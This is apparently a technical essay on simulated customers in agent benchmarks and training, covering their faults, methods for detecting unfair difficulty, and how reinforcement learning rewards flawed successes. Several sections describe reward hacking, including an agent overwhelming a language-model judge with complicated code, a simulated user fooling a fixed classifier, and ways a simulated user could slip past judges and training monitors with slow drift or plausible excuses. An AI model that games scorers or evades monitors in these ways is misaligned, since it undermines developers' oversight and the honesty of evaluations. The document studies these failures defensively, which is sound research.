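The 2.1% figure is the most relevant to invalid difficulty because its definition is the closest to the test in the first section. It is also the most favourable to simulated users, for reasons that may not apply to other benchmarks. Shi and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 to play the customer because it made few critical errors. They scripted the important moments with conditional rules, such as one that tells the customer to ask for express delivery if the agent asks about shipping, and let the model improvise the rest. With only four cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere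 from about 0.6% to 5%.

These errors explain very little of the agents' poor results on the bank tasks. The best agent with a search tool succeeded in about a quarter of attempts, so roughly 140 or more of the 194 conversations probably failed. Even if all four critical errors caused a failure, they would account for about 3% of the failed conversations.

The airline conversations illustrate the faults. Kim and colleagues describe a customer who, according to his instruction, didn't remember his reservation number. He said so at first, but when the agent replied that it couldn't continue without the number, he made up numbers. An agent that can find the booking another way would recover from this. Another customer was supposed to request an extra carry-on bag after booking a flight but never mentioned it, even when the agent asked whether there was anything else. If the correct database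 includes the bag, no agent could have passed.

Neither customer had any reason to obstruct the agent. The first seems to have invented the numbers to be helpful, and the second forgot. A failure reward would still reinforce both behaviours whenever the agent failed.

### Faults that help the agent

The audit by Zheng and colleagues gives the most detailed breakdown of the faults, dividing them into twelve kinds. The table lists seven of these, with error rates for the standard τ-bench simulated customer on shop tasks. The last column is an inference about a state check.

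| Fault | Share of conversations | Likely effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks information early, reveals its instructions or accepts a forbidden option | 44.8% | A leak helps; accepting a forbidden option hurts |
| Leaves out part of its goal | 18.5% | Hurts |
| Invents facts, such as an order number | 16.1% | Hurts unless the agent can check |
| Misapplies an if-then instruction | 13.7% | Hurts if it changes the final request |
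| Ends the conversation early | 8.4% | Hurts |
| Repeats itself and ignores new information | 5.0% | Hurts if the agent runs out of turns |
| Pretends not to know something it was told | 3.7% | Hurts if no tool can recover the fact |

Most of the cheats in the first section resemble behaviors in this table. Withheld information, stalling and invented facts all occur without any reward for failure, at rates between about 4% and 16%, so a group of eight conversations would often include one of them. A model judge produced these figures, and fairly small models (8 to 235 billion parameters) played the customers, so the rates may be higher than for the strongest commercial models.

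Information leaks and easy compromises explain why so many successes involve a fault. Zheng and colleagues call a success illusory if the agent passed even though the simulated customer broke a rule. In one example, the simulator was supposed to ask for expensive hotels first and then for the cheapest of those. It skipped the first step and picked the cheaper of the two hotels on offer. The booking was correct, but the skipped step made the agent's search simpler than intended.

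Their term "unfair failure" refers to a failure in which the simulated customer broke no rule, so blaming the customer would be unfair. Such failures are more likely to be the agent's own fault, although the term is easily misread to mean that the customer caused them. Zheng and colleagues recommend testing agents on conversations where the customer made no mistakes.

The ARGUS experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed the simulated user and measured the effect on the agent. ARGUS keeps the customer's outstanding goals in an ordered list outside the model. On each turn, the model playing the customer updates the list with a few fixed commands before writing its message. With the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as both customer and agent, this raised the customer's behaviour score on shop tasks from 73.1 to 91.3 out of 100, and the agent's success rate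 rose from 50.4% to 64.4%. On airline tasks, the behaviour score rose from 75.1 to 87.0, but the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%.

So removing faults made the shop customers easier to serve and the airline customers harder. Plausibly, forgotten requests and inventions caused most of the problems in the shop, while leaks and easy compromises mattered more in the airline. ARGUS also changes the prompts and the way the customer writes, so better behaviour may not explain the whole effect. Still, a developer can't tell from a lower success rate whether the customer is more or less faulty.

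Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some of these customers to behave well; none were trained to make agents fail. The reward came from a judge that graded every step for soundness, grounding in the facts and obedience to the instruction. The customer trained with reinforcement learning invented less and obeyed more rules than one that had only imitated good examples. But it completed its goals less often (74.9% against 80.1%), mainly because it ended conversations too early. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to stop before it could receive more penalties. If they are right, even a reward for good behaviour can encourage one of the faults that a reward for making agents fail would reinforce directly.

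Average error rates can also hide a model's complete failure in one role. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user at all in PersuadeGym. It was the strongest of the untrained models when Phan and colleagues compared simulated with human behaviour on a different benchmark, so an audit of that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

### What people do differently

That benchmark, RealUserSim by Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), measures how closely a simulated user matches human conversations on several scales. General-purpose models play a character very well (GPT-5.5 scores 99.3 out of 100 for persona) but are much worse at releasing information at a human pace. Claude Opus 5 scores 69.5 for the flow of information and 72.5 for pacing, whereas MIMESIS, the simulator that Phan and colleagues trained on human conversations, scores about 91 on both.

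This fits the finding that early disclosure is the most common fault. Ordinary simulated customers sound like the right person but tell the agent too much too soon. This also gives some support to developers who want more difficult customers, because slower disclosure would make most simulated users more realistic and harder to serve.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users. They attributed the failure to the user in 28 of the human conversations (62.2%) and 18 of the simulated ones (40.0%). With samples this small, the difference could just about be due to chance, but there is no sign that people caused fewer failures than simulated users did.

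An agent can sometimes avoid a failure that begins with the user's mistake. If a customer names the wrong order, the agent may catch the error by reading the details back, which would make the conversation a fair test. But if the customer also confirms the wrong details, the agent has no way to know. The percentages combine both situations, so they don't measure how often human users create invalid difficulty and can't serve as a baseline for simulated users.

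Not every failure caused by a simulated customer is a defect of the simulation. The people in that sample also caused failures, so a simulated customer who never did would be unlike them.

### Should impossible and rude requests stay?

Real customers ask for things they can't have, change their stories and insult the staff. A developer could therefore object that filtering out impossible, contradictory or abusive behaviour removes conversations that a deployed agent has to handle. The evidence that ordinary simulated users are too easy strengthens this objection.

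Phan and colleagues looked at how often people do these things in ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people talked to an AI assistant and also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They used GPT-5.6 to mark each difficult behaviour in every conversation and quote the passage that showed it. This produced 862 instances, which a second pass sorted into 13 kinds.

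The most common kind, with 285 instances, was judging an answer by a standard the person had never stated. The next most common were adding or tightening requirements after the assistant had made progress (94) and refusing to answer a clarifying question or answering it only partly (78). The other ten kinds include persisting with a request after the assistant has explained that it's impossible, contradicting an earlier statement, and belittling the assistant. None of the ten had more than 78 instances, so each occurred in at most 3.6% of conversations.

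Human users do behave this way, but the kinds of behaviour that most resemble cheating are uncommon among them. If an agent succeeds in 80% of ordinary conversations, and 3.6% of customers insist on something impossible in a way that always counts as a failure, the agent's success rate drops to about 77%. A simulated user that has learned to make the same demand every time reduces it to zero. Each simulated conversation might pass for a real one, but as a set they would look nothing like a real company's conversations with its customers.

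These frequencies have weaknesses. The people in ThoughtTrace were using a general assistant, and customers waiting for a late refund may be less patient. The annotator was a model, which could count an unspoken thought as difficult behaviour even if nothing in the conversation showed it. The published percentages also imply a total of about 700 instances, not 862. Phan and colleagues warn that the counts describe this sample and not people in general. A company could get much better numbers from its own records.

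How common difficult customers are determines how much weight they should have in an estimate of everyday performance, but whether a particular conversation is fair depends on the scoring. For example, the most common difficult behaviour in the sample is holding the agent to an unstated standard. If the customer's own verdict decides the result, an agent that did everything it was asked to do can fail because of this behaviour. A state check doesn't measure the customer's private opinion, so the behaviour doesn't affect the agent's score unless it changes what the customer requests.

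The bank tasks show how a developer can include awkward behaviour without making the test unfair. In one, the customer disputes some transactions, and the system lists the disputes as still under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved them all and asks for the money. Many agents pay without checking. An agent can look up the status and see that the claim is false, and refusing to pay leaves the database in the correct state. Another rule has the customer say, after the agent has frozen three debit cards, that one of them was in a jacket pocket all along. For every task, Shi and colleagues had reviewers work through at least one correct solution by hand.

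In both cases the author decided on the difficulty before the conversation began and set the correct answer to match. When a customer improvises an impossible demand halfway through, the correct answer stays the same, so the score no longer measures how well the agent dealt with the demand, even if the demand is as realistic as a scripted one. Realism is a good reason to write some tasks around Mei Davis's standing desk, but it doesn't justify counting the agent as having failed when the task specified that she wanted a chair.

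Rudeness needs less care because it rarely changes the correct result, and hand-written difficult customers are already somewhat rude. The main exception is a customer who answers every question with an insult.

Telling a model to be difficult may also produce a caricature. Phan and colleagues cite a finding from RealUserSim that written directions lead to exaggerated behaviour, to a degree that depends on the model. Their own training tries to avoid this by rewarding natural and well-timed behaviour. When they train MIMESIS on customer-support scenarios, a third of the examples have no imposed difficulty and the rest each call for one of the 13 kinds. A judge rates how clearly the behaviour appears ($e$), whether it comes at a suitable moment ($p$), how natural it is ($n$) and whether it fits the facts and policies of the scenario ($c$). The reward is

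$$r = \frac{2.0\,e + 1.5\,p + 1.0\,n + 0.5\,c}{5.0}$$

The simulated customer isn't rewarded for the agent's failure, but consistency with the scenario has the smallest weight in its reward. If each rating runs from 0 to 1, a customer who is convincingly awkward but ignores the facts completely can still earn 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee that the customer respected every constraint. This may be tolerable for training a robust agent, but consistency matters most when deciding whether a particular failure was the agent's fault, and the reward does little to enforce it.

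Another check on realism is whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people. In the comparison by Phan and colleagues, the agent's success rate with every simulator trained for the role was within 10.3 points of its 63.6% rate with people, while its rate with every general-purpose model was off by at least 14.9 points. But a simulator can match the human rate without being realistic. Suppose the agent succeeds 83% of the time with a cooperative simulated customer. If that customer demands the impossible in a little under a quarter of its conversations, the average falls to about 64%, almost exactly the human rate, even though no agent could succeed in those conversations.

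## Tests of methods for detecting invalid difficulty

A success rate doesn't show whether the simulated users behaved fairly, so a developer has to check individual conversations. The methods below differ in the evidence they use, and a simulated user can evade any of them by cheating in a way that evidence doesn't capture.

### Logs and database records

The most reliable check compares what the simulated customer says with what the software recorded. If a customer named Mei Davis claims that her exchange didn't go through, a program can look up the order. A language model may first need to extract the claim from her message, but the comparison doesn't require judging her tone or motives.

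In the kettle conversation from Sharma and colleagues, the agent falsely claimed to have submitted a return. The customer then wrote that she had submitted the return and could see the recorded refund route, although she had no tools for viewing records and no refund route had been recorded. Someone reading only the messages would find the two sides in agreement and would need the log to see that both were wrong.

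Jain and Sandhu measured how much checking a log of tool calls adds to a judge's evaluation. The benchmark lists the changes each telecom customer should make to her phone's settings, and a program compared this list with her tool calls in 658 conversations. This check found the 54 conversations (8.2%), mentioned earlier, in which the customer skipped an action. The judge had passed 23 of them on every applicable criterion. In 20 of the 54, the judge had passed the customer on a criterion directly relevant to the skipped action, so a lack of suitable criteria can't explain why the judge missed it.

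The judge's true error rate could be higher or lower than 23 out of 54. The comparison shows that a customer didn't change a setting, but not whether the agent asked her to. If the agent never mentioned the setting, the agent was at fault and the judge was right to pass the customer, which would lower the rate. The rate would be higher if the judge failed the other 31 customers for something unrelated, such as giving their phone numbers too early, without noticing the missing action.

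Counting the missing actions as faults would have lowered each model's share of faithful telecom conversations by 0.9 to 7.0 percentage points, without changing the models' ranking. Jain and Sandhu could run this check only on telecoms because the other domains have no comparable list of customer actions.

A log exposes false claims of failure, invented test results and skipped actions, but a simulated user can evade it by making claims that no log covers. Davis could say that the confirmation email never arrived, or that the black chair looks too small in the photograph. A simulated user can also delay an action. If the program checks only whether the telecom customer eventually switched off airplane mode, she can wait to do so until the agent has given up.

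### Repeated attempts

A developer can also test whether a customer is possible to satisfy by letting the same agent, or a stronger one, try again. One genuine success proves that at least one conversation with this customer was winnable. A series of failures is much weaker evidence that she is impossible. As explained earlier, $n$ independent attempts with a solve rate of $p$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is therefore

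$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| True solve rate | Chance that eight attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 299 |

At a solve rate of 10%, the developer needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Eight failures in a row rule out only solve rates above about 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

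These errors matter most when impossible customers are rare. Suppose one customer in ten is impossible and the other nine are fair, each with a solve rate of 0.1. A developer who discards every customer that produces eight failures in eight attempts removes all the impossible ones, along with 43% of the fair ones. Only about a fifth of the discarded customers are impossible. The rest are fair but difficult customers, which a search for weaknesses was supposed to find.

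Results from Sharma and colleagues suggest how often such a rule would wrongly flag ordinary customers. With the standard simulated customer in the shop, the chance that four attempts all fail was 21% for gemini-3.8-flash, 30% for gpt-5.6-sol and 44% for gpt-5.4-nano. On the airline tasks, it was 43% for gemini-3.8-flash and 75% for gpt-5.4-nano. A few of these tasks may be unsolvable, but every agent had the same tasks, so the large differences between agents show that the rule mostly measures the agent's ability.

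The test needs fewer attempts with a stronger agent. If the agent's solve rate is 0.4, six attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. But the agent has to be stronger at the task being tested. Sharma and colleagues treat gpt-5.6-sol as the larger model, yet it succeeded less often than gemini-3.8-flash with the standard customer in the shop.

The stronger agent also has a different conversation with Davis, and might file her exchange before the point where she would have obstructed the weaker agent. Its success then proves that she can be satisfied, but not that the weaker agent had a fair chance. A developer should also read the successful conversation to check that the agent didn't pass by skipping Davis's confirmation.

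Repeated attempts catch cheats that work every time, such as a constant demand for a standing desk, but they are poor at catching a customer who cheats only some of the time. If Davis makes three out of four conversations impossible and a perfect agent succeeds in the rest, all eight attempts fail only 10% of the time, so the test clears her the other 90%.

### Goal trackers and contradiction checks

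A goal tracker follows each part of the customer's private goal, so it can show when she forgot a request, left too early or replaced one goal with another. It can in principle detect that a demand for a desk is wrong when her task is to get a chair.

The tracker in StressSim is too coarse for some of this because its prompt calls for one entry per objective, such as exchanging an item, not one per detail. If Davis confirms the grey chair instead of the black one, the entry for the exchange can still move from "in progress" to "completed". The tracker also works from the conversation without the tool calls, so it may mark an exchange as completed when the agent has only claimed to have made it. The human validation by Sharma and colleagues covers their judges but not the tracker, so the tracker's error rate is unknown.

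A more detailed tracker could record every value and the turn in which the customer gave it. A program could then compare the last confirmed chair with the one in the private goal, and check whether Davis named it before the agent filed the exchange. This would catch late disclosure as well as contradictory demands. Translating ordinary speech into values would be the difficult step, since a customer may say "the second one" or "same as before, but in black".

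Contradictions are easier to detect because a judge doesn't need to know the private goal. In the validation by Sharma and colleagues, the judge agreed closely with both human annotators about whether customers contradicted themselves. However, the published figures imply that it found only three contradictory customers in 100 conversations. Both annotators agreed about all three, and one annotator found a fourth. So few cases can't show how well the judge would detect many different kinds of contradiction.

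Jain and Sandhu list self-contradiction among their 19 kinds of fault, but none of their 2,141 criteria tests for it. They require every criterion to cite an exact passage in the customer's instructions, and perhaps a self-contradiction seldom violates such a passage.

A consistency check can miss a customer who is trying to make the agent fail, because a customer can be stubborn without contradicting herself. Davis can ask for the desk in her first message and keep asking until the conversation ends. She can also refuse to name a replacement every time the agent asks. The check might also flag a fair customer who starts with a return and then decides on an exchange. It therefore has to distinguish a contradiction that leaves the agent with the wrong final request from an ordinary change of mind.

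### Language-model judges

Judges can in principle recognise every cheat described in the first section if given the right evidence. StressSim uses two judges. The first tracks which necessary facts the customer has supplied. It counts a fact only if the customer states it before the agent does or explicitly accepts it after the agent brings it up. The second assesses the customer's behaviour.

The published prompt for the second judge includes the conversation but not the private goal or the agent's tool calls. The judge therefore has to assess whether Davis is pursuing her assigned goal without being given that goal. If she asks for a desk throughout, this judge may classify her as a determined customer, but the first judge should detect that she never chose the black chair. If she mentions the black chair once and then insists on the desk, she has supplied the fact, and only the second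 judge's checks on consistency and progress can catch her.

To test both judges, Sharma and colleagues had two people label 100 conversations with the same criteria. They report agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall. "Missed" means the annotator found a fault that the judge did not.

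| Criterion | Judge found a fault | Annotator 1 agreed | Annotator 2 agreed | Missed, according to 1 and 2 | κ with 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 19 | 14 | 19 | 3 and 1 | 0.729 and 0.968 |
| Self-consistent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 and 0 | 0.852 and 1.000 |
| Allows progress | 25 | 23 | 25 | 1 and 2 | 0.919 and 0.948 |
| Not repetitive | 20 | 19 | 20 | 2 and 0 | 0.908 and 1.000 |
| Pursues the goal | 29 | 26 | 28 | 6 and 2 | 0.787 and 0.928 |
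| Supplied the necessary facts | 13 | 3 | 8 | 0 and 0 | 0.343 and 0.736 |
| Valid overall | 49 | 38 | 44 | 5 and 3 | 0.679 and 0.840 |

The judge and the annotators agreed least on whether the customer had supplied the necessary facts. The judge decided that 13 customers hadn't, but one annotator agreed about only three of them and the other about eight. The annotators also disagreed with each other more on this question than on any other (κ = 0.525), so people evidently also find it hard to decide whether a vague phrase conveys a fact.

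Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error, because the judge rejected some acceptable customers but missed none who had withheld a fact. That is reasonable for this criterion, although the finding that it missed none is based on only three withholding customers according to one annotator and eight according to the other. A judge that misses 30% of withholding customers would still catch all eight about 6% of the time. Wrong rejections also harm a search by steering it away from customers who reveal facts indirectly or late but still fairly.

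The judge's overall verdicts appear accurate. It caught 88% of the conversations that the first annotator considered invalid and 94% of those that the second considered invalid. It wrongly rejected 19% and 9%, respectively, of the conversations they considered valid. These rates easily meet the break-even condition described earlier, which requires catching slightly more than one cheat in eight if there are no false alarms.

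But those detection rates depend on how Sharma and colleagues chose the sample. They deliberately took about equal numbers of conversations that the judge had accepted and rejected, whereas in the experiments themselves the judge accepted at least 90% of first attempts by the optimised customers. Unlike the detection rates, the share of *accepted* conversations that are invalid carries over to such a mixture. The first annotator found 5 invalid conversations among the 51 accepted ones, and the second found 3.

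Suppose the judge accepts 950 of 1,000 conversations and rejects 50. At the first annotator's rates, about 93 of the accepted conversations and 39 of the rejected ones are invalid, so the judge catches 39 of 132 invalid conversations, or about 30%. At the second annotator's rates, it catches about 45%. These estimates are very rough because they depend on a few missed cases and the sample may have a different mix of customers from the main experiments. Both still exceed the break-even threshold, but by much less than 88% or 94% would.

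The published description of the sample also doesn't separate optimised customers from ordinary ones, so readers can't tell from the validation whether the judge makes more mistakes with customers that a search has selected for passing the judge's checks. Sharma and colleagues warn that their method might exploit a judge if a judge also decided whether the agent had succeeded. The method could also exploit the judges that decide whether the customer was valid.

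Jain and Sandhu's judge has better evidence about the goal because it applies criteria written for each task from the private instructions. It also grades one criterion at a time, without knowing which model played the customer, so a fluent customer's otherwise good behaviour is less likely to hide a missing request. But a second model can't fully make up for missing criteria, and the log check shows that a judge can wrongly pass a customer even when a relevant criterion exists.

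A simulated user could satisfy any of these judges by giving a plausible excuse at the right moment. Davis could postpone her confirmation because she needs to measure her office, then because she wants to ask her partner, and then because she has to leave. Each message sounds reasonable, and a judge that rejects such excuses will also reject some that real customers give truthfully.

### Classifiers trained on real conversations

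A developer can train a classifier to tell simulated conversations from real ones, instead of asking a judge whether a customer seems natural. The developer then doesn't have to list everything that makes people sound human, because the classifier can learn patterns in wording, message length and how quickly people reveal information.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tested such a classifier as a reward for UserLM-2.0, a simulated user with 8 billion parameters. The classifier has 395 million. For each task, it learned from one real conversation with a chatbot and one simulated conversation. The simulated user then received a point for naturalness whenever the classifier rated its messages as more likely real than simulated. A separate reward encouraged it to convey all the details of its task.

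When the classifier stayed fixed, the simulated user maximised the naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers read its conversations and found that it had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that this particular classifier wrongly scored as natural.

They then tested several simulated users with three other detectors: a new classifier trained separately for each simulated user, one trained on all of them together, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if at least one detector gave it a 50% or higher chance of being human. The last column gives the new classifier's average probability that a conversation was real.

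| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that passed | Probability of being real |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Judge rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Judge choosing between simulated and real | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| None | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 9.4% |
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3% |
| Real people | 100.0% | 96.4% |

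The first three rows show the rewards that, as mentioned earlier, worked worse than none.

Retraining the classifier during the run prevented the worst of this. Every 25 steps, the researchers gave it new examples from the simulated user, along with older ones so that it would still recognise earlier tricks. But the last column suggests that the problem remained, because a new classifier recognised the finished UserLM-2.0 more easily than the starting model. Retraining kept the simulated user from exploiting any one set of the classifier's weaknesses for long, but didn't make it hard to distinguish from people.

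These experiments didn't reward the simulated user for an agent's failures. A user rewarded for failures would have a second reason to look for weaknesses in the classifier, because any invalid behaviour the classifier accepts could also earn the failure reward. Even a perfect classifier would miss some cheats. Real people sometimes ask for impossible things, so the classifier has little evidence against a single natural-sounding demand for a desk. It also can't compare the customer's messages with the assistant's replies, because the researchers left the replies out after finding that their style revealed which conversations were simulated.

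Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a judge for a similar purpose, but give it more context. The judge sees a person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one of which the person really wrote. It rates on a scale from 1 to 7 which reply is human. It considers what each reply responds to, what the person was probably trying to achieve, and whether the style fits. It also deducts points for four patterns:

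- The reply copies phrases from the person's earlier messages without a good reason. (A program first searches for repeated sequences of five words.)
- The reply takes the wrong side of the conversation, or addresses someone who isn't taking part.
- The reply attacks or corrects a claim that nobody made.
- The reply looks like a chatbot's, with features such as action plans, section headings or stock reassurance.

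Attacks on claims that nobody made are the most relevant to customer service. They include invented motives and repeated challenges that don't follow from the conversation. Davis does something close to this when she falsely accuses the agent of ordering the wrong chair. The prompt also tells the judge not to penalise a change of subject merely because it doesn't answer the previous message. This is sensible for casual chat, where people often change the subject, but in customer service it could let Davis avoid confirming her order by asking about something else.

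The judge's highest ratings were themselves a warning sign. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the simulated user could earn ratings that made it seem more human than the real person. They treated this as reward hacking and stopped increasing the reward above a rating of 5:

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

where $s$ is the rating. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real ones, which addresses the kind of trick that defeated UserLM-2.0's fixed classifier.

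The result was checked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge and with 360 human participants. In chat conversations, participants picked the simulated reply as the human one 57% of the time, significantly more often than chance. In Reddit discussions, they picked it 50% of the time. The second judge was at least as accurate as the participants in most comparisons. These results suggest that the simulated user had learned more than the first judge's preferences, although its chat replies could still seem more human than the real person's.

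If people can't distinguish a simulated user's replies from real ones, neither a classifier nor a human reader can use unnatural writing as a sign of cheating. To detect invalid difficulty, they would have to rely on the customer's goal, the agent's actions and what happened over the whole conversation. The judge also needs a real reply to the same conversation, which a developer won't have once the simulated customer and the agent diverge from the real conversation.

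### Monitoring a training run

Some problems are easier to see across thousands of conversations than in any one of them. Cai and colleagues use a supervising model, normally Claude Opus 5, to check the conversations, tool calls, rewards and training statistics for such problems at regular intervals. It can make changes while the run continues, and undo any that don't help.

Their most detailed records come from two runs of 624 steps on ColBench, where an agent writes a Python function from an incomplete request. A simulated collaborator knows the correct solution and answers the agent's questions. The supervisor found and repaired a faulty counter that had deadlocked 41% of conversations. The counter was supposed to check that the agent asked enough questions, but it ignored turns that contained both a question and an answer. The effect on the average score would have looked much like that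 of a weak agent.

The supervisor also noticed problems that made the task too easy. When it let the simulated collaborator give three facts per reply instead of one, the collaborator gave away the correct solution in replies of 837 characters. When it let the collaborator volunteer facts more often, one measure of success rose, but the rate at which the agent asked questions fell from 40% to 26%. The supervisor reversed both changes. The second case shows why a monitor should track behaviour as well as the score, because the change would have looked helpful from the score alone.

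Two controls meant to limit leaks didn't work as their names implied. One capped the number of facts the collaborator could reveal but didn't count repeats, so the collaborator could disclose the same facts without limit. The other blocked one type of fact, which made up 8% of the total, but the leak involved another type, which made up 18%. Cai and colleagues report no fix for either. A developer who knew only that these controls were switched on might have assumed that leaks were impossible.

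The supervisor made mistakes too. Cai and colleagues record three explanations that they later withdrew, and some effects took longer to appear than the supervisor's ten-step test allowed. One setting produced no change in the score larger than the noise, which they put at 0.228. They don't report how many faults the supervisor missed or how often it raised a false alarm, so its successes are useful examples but don't establish a detection rate.

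A simulated user rewarded when the agent fails could evade a similar monitor by changing slowly. Suppose the agent normally succeeds 60% of the time, and the monitor can't detect changes in that rate smaller than 22.8 percentage points. The user could make more than a third of its conversations impossible before the success rate fell by that much. It could also keep its usual message length and number of turns, so the other statistics stayed the same. If it cheated from the first step, the monitor would have no honest behaviour for comparison.

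More specific statistics would help, such as how often simulated customers refuse an offer that matches their private goal, or leave without confirming it. An increase in either would be suspicious even if the success rate stayed the same. The simulated user could still switch to a cheat that the statistics don't cover, so someone would have to keep reading a sample of failed conversations.

### Why ordinary accuracy is too optimistic

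Optimisation steers a simulated user towards whatever the detector tends to miss, so a detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes is likely to be too high. The clearest measured example is the fixed classifier for UserLM-2.0, which the simulated user learned to fool. Retesting the classifier on the original conversations would not have revealed this.

Luck contributes as well. Suppose a judge catches 90% of invalid conversations, and a search tries 20 invalid customers once each. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one customer escapes is

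$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If that customer also made the agent fail, the search will rank it highly.

A developer needs to measure the detector's accuracy on conversations produced at the end of the optimisation. The most useful ones are failures that the detector accepted as valid, because any undetected cheating would be among them. People should read these alongside the private goal and tool calls. If they read 59 randomly chosen accepted failures and find no cheating, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such failures are invalid, assuming the readers make no mistakes. A random sample of all conversations would be less informative, since it would include many successes and obvious rejections.

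It also helps to keep one detector out of the reward, as Wang and colleagues did with their second judge. If the simulated user's score keeps improving on the detector used in training but gets worse on the other, the simulated user is probably exploiting the first. This works only if the detectors have different weaknesses, and two language models that read the same conversation may both accept Davis's excuses. Where a log applies, it is a better second check, because the simulated user's wording can't add a missing tool call to it.

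## Training studies: what the agent learns

No detector catches every invalid conversation, and the agent trains on the ones the detector misses. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the agent has already tried, so the effect of an unfair customer depends on which of those responses, if any, earned a reward.

### One success in eight

Suppose Mei Davis demands a standing desk and turns down every chair, while the correct database still contains an exchange of the blue chair for the black one. The agent has eight conversations with her. Many training systems use the version of the group-relative update that divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$:

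$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SimRec*, use this version with groups of eight to train an agent that recommends products. (They add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ so that the program never divides by zero.)

If the agent declines the desk in all eight conversations, every $A_i$ is zero, and the developer has only wasted some computing time.

Now suppose that in one of the eight rollouts the agent stops asking and exchanges the blue chair for the black one without Davis's consent. The final database happens to match the correct one, so the rollout gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is now 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The unauthorised exchange has an $A_i$ of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each of the seven correct refusals has an $A_i$ of $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. The update therefore reinforces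 only the unauthorised exchange, which was wrongly scored as a success.

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives rare successes more weight, which is useful when they are real. In a group with four successes and four failures, each success has an $A_i$ of +1, so the unauthorised exchange gets more than two and a half times as much reinforcement as an ordinary success.

A lucky match can be rare and still affect what the agent learns. An agent that picks a replacement chair at random matches the database about one time in eleven. If it does this in a tenth of its conversations, about 7% of groups contain a match, and the agent learns nothing from the other 93%. If it does so in half of its conversations, 31% of groups contain a match. Most of the unauthorised exchanges still fail, but a refusal always fails, so on average the update makes the agent more likely to file an exchange.

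Dropping groups of rollouts that all receive the same reward is a common safeguard, but it doesn't help against reward hacking. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a customer-service agent on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with eight rollouts per task, and drops every group in which all the rollouts failed or all succeeded. This saves effort, but the dropped groups are harmless because they contain no differences to learn from. A group in which the agent fooled the scorer in one rollout passes the filter because its rewards differ.

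Small penalties can also turn a harmless group into a harmful one. SENTINEL deducts 0.15 each time the agent repeats an identical tool call, and 0.0001 for every token beyond a length limit. Suppose all eight conversations about the desk fail, and in one of them the agent looks up the same order twice. The rewards are seven zeros and one −0.15. Because $\sigma$ shrinks along with the differences between rewards, the conversation with the repeated lookup gets an $A_i$ of −2.65, the same as if it were the only failure among the eight. With a length penalty, the shortest failed conversations get the most reinforcement, so a customer who can't be satisfied would teach the agent to give up quickly. This follows from the formula; Wang and colleagues don't report it as a finding. A developer can avoid the problem by dropping groups based on task success alone, before subtracting any penalties.

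*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a changing simulated environment, reports a real case in which training reinforced behavior that fooled the scorer. The researchers trained an agent with a reward that came partly from a language-model judge. In search tasks where a correct solution needed only one action that changes data, the agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into that action. The code overwhelmed the judge, which passed answers it should have failed. Adding a check on the style of the output solved the problem in later runs.

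No simulated user caused this, and the agent learned to succeed dishonestly even though nothing suggests that the tasks were impossible to complete honestly. A simulated customer whose demands can't be met leaves the agent no honest way to succeed.

### A customer who pays for giving in

The agent usually learns nothing from the desk demand. Falsely claiming that the service failed can do more damage if the customer's own verdict decides the score. Suppose that Davis receives the correct service and then complains that the exchange never went through. She says she is dissatisfied 60% of the time if the agent checks the order and stands by it, but only 10% of the time if the agent gives her a refund she isn't owed. (These figures are invented.) Correct service then earns an average score of 0.4, and giving in earns 0.9.

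In a group where the agent gives in half the time, the expected mean reward is 0.65. On average, correct service earns 0.25 less than this and the refund earns 0.25 more. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into about −0.52 and +0.52, so each update tends to make refunds more common.

This is harder to notice than the desk. Even if the agent always serves Davis correctly, her verdicts will differ within about 98% of groups, so a filter that drops uniform groups removes only about 2% of them. A 40% solve rate also looks like a well-chosen difficulty. As the agent switches to refunds, its measured success rate rises from 40% to 90%, while the share of customers it serves correctly falls from 100% to zero. A developer who watched only the success rate would think training was going well.

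Adding a state check to the reward can reverse the incentive. Let $w$ be the weight on the state check and $1 - w$ the weight on Davis's verdict. Correct service earns $w + 0.4(1 - w)$ and the refund earns $0.9(1 - w)$, so correct service pays better when

$$w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

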